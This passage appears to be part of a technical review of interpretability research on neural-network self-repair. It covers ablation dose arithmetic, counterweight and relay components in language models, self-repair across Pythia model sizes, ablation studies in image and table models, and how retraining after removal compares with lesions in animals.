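Four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) judged whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Setting a core neuron to a value v gives a dose of

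dose = 2 × (m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement (a dose of +1), a′ is its activation on the partner (a dose of −1), and m is the midpoint between them (a dose of 0).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On a scale where the true activation is +1 and the false one is −1, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2 × 3 ÷ (−4) = −1.5, where 3 is the midpoint of the two activations and −4 is the false activation minus the true one. An experimenter who meant to delete the signal for "true" has therefore inserted an exaggerated signal for "false". If the two activations are 3.5 and 2.5, zeroing gives a dose of −6. Mean and resample ablation also give different statements different doses, which the experimenter does not choose.

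The proposed law describes how another component's contribution to the verdict depends on the dose:

E = own + gain × dose

E is how far the correct verdict's lead falls when the experimenter replaces a component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, while the core is still under its dose. A negative E means the component opposes the correct verdict. "Own" is the part of E that doesn't depend on the core, and the gain is how strongly E changes with the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

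For one neuron in Qwen, own is about −1.79 and the gain is −1.16. The law gives an E of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core carries the opposite signal. The neuron pushes against the correct verdict in all three cases, but less strongly as the core's signal is removed and then reversed, as a suppressor should.

The researchers examined 81 neurons and parts of attention heads that the core's signal could reach. The gain differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict E at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing each component's average).

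#### How general the law is

Saying that 68 of 81 components follow the law overstates how well it holds, because a component counted if its gain was not zero, whether or not its response was straight. The test doses also lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should do well. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their data don't favour a straight line over other smooth shapes. Beyond −1 the line fails for most components, so it can't predict what happens when zeroing a neuron takes it to −6.

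A gradual response seems to count against a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost, but averaging could also produce one, because each measurement is an average over about 500 pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, and those doses were spread evenly from +1 to −1, the average would still be a straight line. Fitting the law to individual statements would test for this.

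A component with a negative gain can still support the correct verdict. One part of an attention head in Mistral has an own value of 0.302 and a gain of −0.083. It supports the correct verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is reversed. It meets the definition of a counterweight but behaves like a backup that was already partly active before the reversal.

This matters for the test on GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative gains. Five of the seven are heads that Wang's team had labelled backups. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup was really the release of an existing coupling. But Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group already added 0.57 to the right name's lead before the removal, and added more afterwards. The response may well be gradual, but it looks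 more like extra support than released opposition. (The two papers measure contributions differently, so this comparison isn't exact.)

The researchers' choice of components also limits the claim. They searched the weights for components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, then tested them on a task whose answer is "true" or "false". They say that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. The GPT-2 test is useful because other researchers had picked the heads, but it also uses a task with a one-word answer, and a single head had a gain seven times as large as any other.

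The better a component's input weights matched the core's output, the larger its gain tended to be in magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match did not predict the sign of the gain, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay in advance.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked for it, far less than Rushing and Nanda had estimated. The two results are compatible, because swapping in an opposite signal need not shrink the running total, whereas deleting a head does. The dose experiments are good evidence that some apparent repair, though not necessarily all of it, is suppression already at work in the intact network.

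### Larger models and other architectures

Self-repair also varies with model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares six Pythia models, all trained on the same text, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The researchers removed heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution to that name's lead had fallen by 0.5. The model with 410 million weights made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the lead in the model with 12 billion was still down by about 0.38.

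A second experiment removed a contribution of about 0.8 to the right name's lead and broke down the rest of the network's response by source. The last column is the lost contribution minus the total restored, so a negative value means the lead grew.

| Model | Contribution lost | Restored by weaker suppression | By other heads | By feed-forward blocks | By rescaling | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
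| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The smallest model recovered mainly because its suppressor heads suppressed less, and the next smallest recovered almost entirely through other heads. So the kind of component responsible for most of the recovery can differ even within one model family. The largest model has little suppression to release, since its suppressors normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest.

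The small net response of the other heads in the 12-billion-parameter model is misleading, however. When Gupta and colleagues held the 34 most helpful of these heads at their normal outputs, the remaining loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88. Changes in those 34 heads had clearly been reducing the loss, and changes in other heads may have cancelled most of this effect.

In another test, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads and left it in place elsewhere. The suppressors had a weaker effect, but the backups hardly responded, although they had when the retrieval heads were removed completely. The backups seem to depend on wider changes in the network, which a direct match between two sets of weights would not capture.

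The trend with size also appeared when the researchers rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, a common way of shrinking a model. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in another family, OPT. All these results come from one type of sentence and one trained network of each size. If they hold more widely, equal deficits in a small and a large model would mean that the ablated heads contributed more in the small one.

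#### Image and table models

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence. Mean-ablating one block of the smallest classifier lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. As a control, they made an equally large change at the same place but scrambled which numbers it affected. Accuracy fell by almost exactly as much, so most of the loss came from disturbing the network at a sensitive point rather than from losing what the block had computed. In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only on attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did, so the method can detect lost information.

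Removing all six attention blocks at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the deficits from removing each one separately. Scrambled changes to the same blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when the experimenters scrambled neighbouring blocks in the same way so that their effects could still add up. So the blocks together supply information that ablating them one at a time does not reveal.

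Kousar and Zia call this compensation, but it can happen without any block responding to the removal. Suppose the correct label leads by 2.5 and each of three blocks adds 1 to that lead. The label stays ahead after the removal of any one block and falls behind after the removal of all three, even though the other blocks' outputs never change. Distinguishing this from self-repair would require measuring those outputs, as the language-model studies did.

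Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six models that predict a missing column in a table. They skipped one layer and read out a prediction after each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the predictions often got worse and then recovered over the next few layers. Most models could not recover from losing the first layer, which seems to convert the table into a form that the later layers can use.

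### Retraining after removal

Self-repair happens immediately, so the measured effect of an ordinary ablation always includes it. To create the counterpart of a chronic lesion, an experimenter has to retrain the remaining network so that its weights change.

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a network predicts y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the data, y always equals x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. After training, the network may give x₁ a weight of 1 and ignore x₂.

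| Test | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Variance in y explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| x₁ set to its mean | No effect | 0 | 0% |
| x₁ removed, then retrained | None | 0.9 | 81% |

The 100-point deficit before retraining measures how much this network relied on x₁. Retraining reduces the deficit to 19 points, which measures how much of the information in x₁ was available nowhere else.

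Sara Hooker and colleagues turned the second measurement into a method called remove and retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They blanked out some of the pixels in both the training and the test images, then trained a new network on the altered training images so that the test images matched its training distribution. With a random 90% of the pixels blank, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.7% for complete images. Most pixels therefore carry information that the others also carry, but this is little evidence of which pixels the original network used.

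Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller often retrain it to recover lost accuracy. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Song Han and colleagues removed the smallest weights from AlexNet, an image classifier. Without retraining, they could remove about half before accuracy suffered. When they retrained the remaining weights, they could remove 89%, going from 61 million to 6.7 million, with no loss of accuracy. So removing a weight may harm a trained network even if the network could do just as well without it after retraining.

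Without retraining, a pruned network can compensate only through self-repair, which may be small. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of the eligible attention heads, the average net repair was around zero and showed no clear trend with size. Random pruning can also remove the heads that would have compensated.

Balef and colleagues also trained a smaller design from scratch. A model with one layer, applied up to six times in a row, performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. A model that used its one layer only once did much worse. The task evidently doesn't need six different sets of weights, but this doesn't show that the layers of an ordinary six-layer model all do the same thing.

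#### Where the comparison with brains fails

Self-repair is more like an immediate remote effect than a recovery. The nearest case in animals is the cat whose orienting returned as soon as cooling silenced a competing area. The finches' recovery probably changed the neurons themselves. An ablation never alters the weights, so the network runs normally as soon as the experimenter restores the head.

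Researchers can also hold every later component of an artificial network at its normal output, to separate a head's direct effect from the responses to its loss. Nobody can do this in a brain. Brain connections also run in loops, whereas in one pass through a transformer a head affects only the layers after it, so ablating it can't disturb the components that supply its input.

Retraining is an imperfect model of a chronic lesion because it depends on practice with the right answers. The experimenter chooses the training examples, the training time and which weights may change, and each choice affects how much performance returns. Otchy and colleagues' finches and rats recovered without practice. A closer model of their recovery would adjust only the threshold of each remaining unit until its average activity returned to normal, without using the right answers.

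The result of retraining can also depend on whether it starts from the old weights. Retraining a pruned network is like letting an animal practise after a lesion, whereas remove and retrain starts from scratch, like a lesion made before the animal has learned the task. These two kinds of lesion had different effects in Kawai and colleagues' rats, which kept their skill if lesioned after learning it but never learned it if lesioned before.
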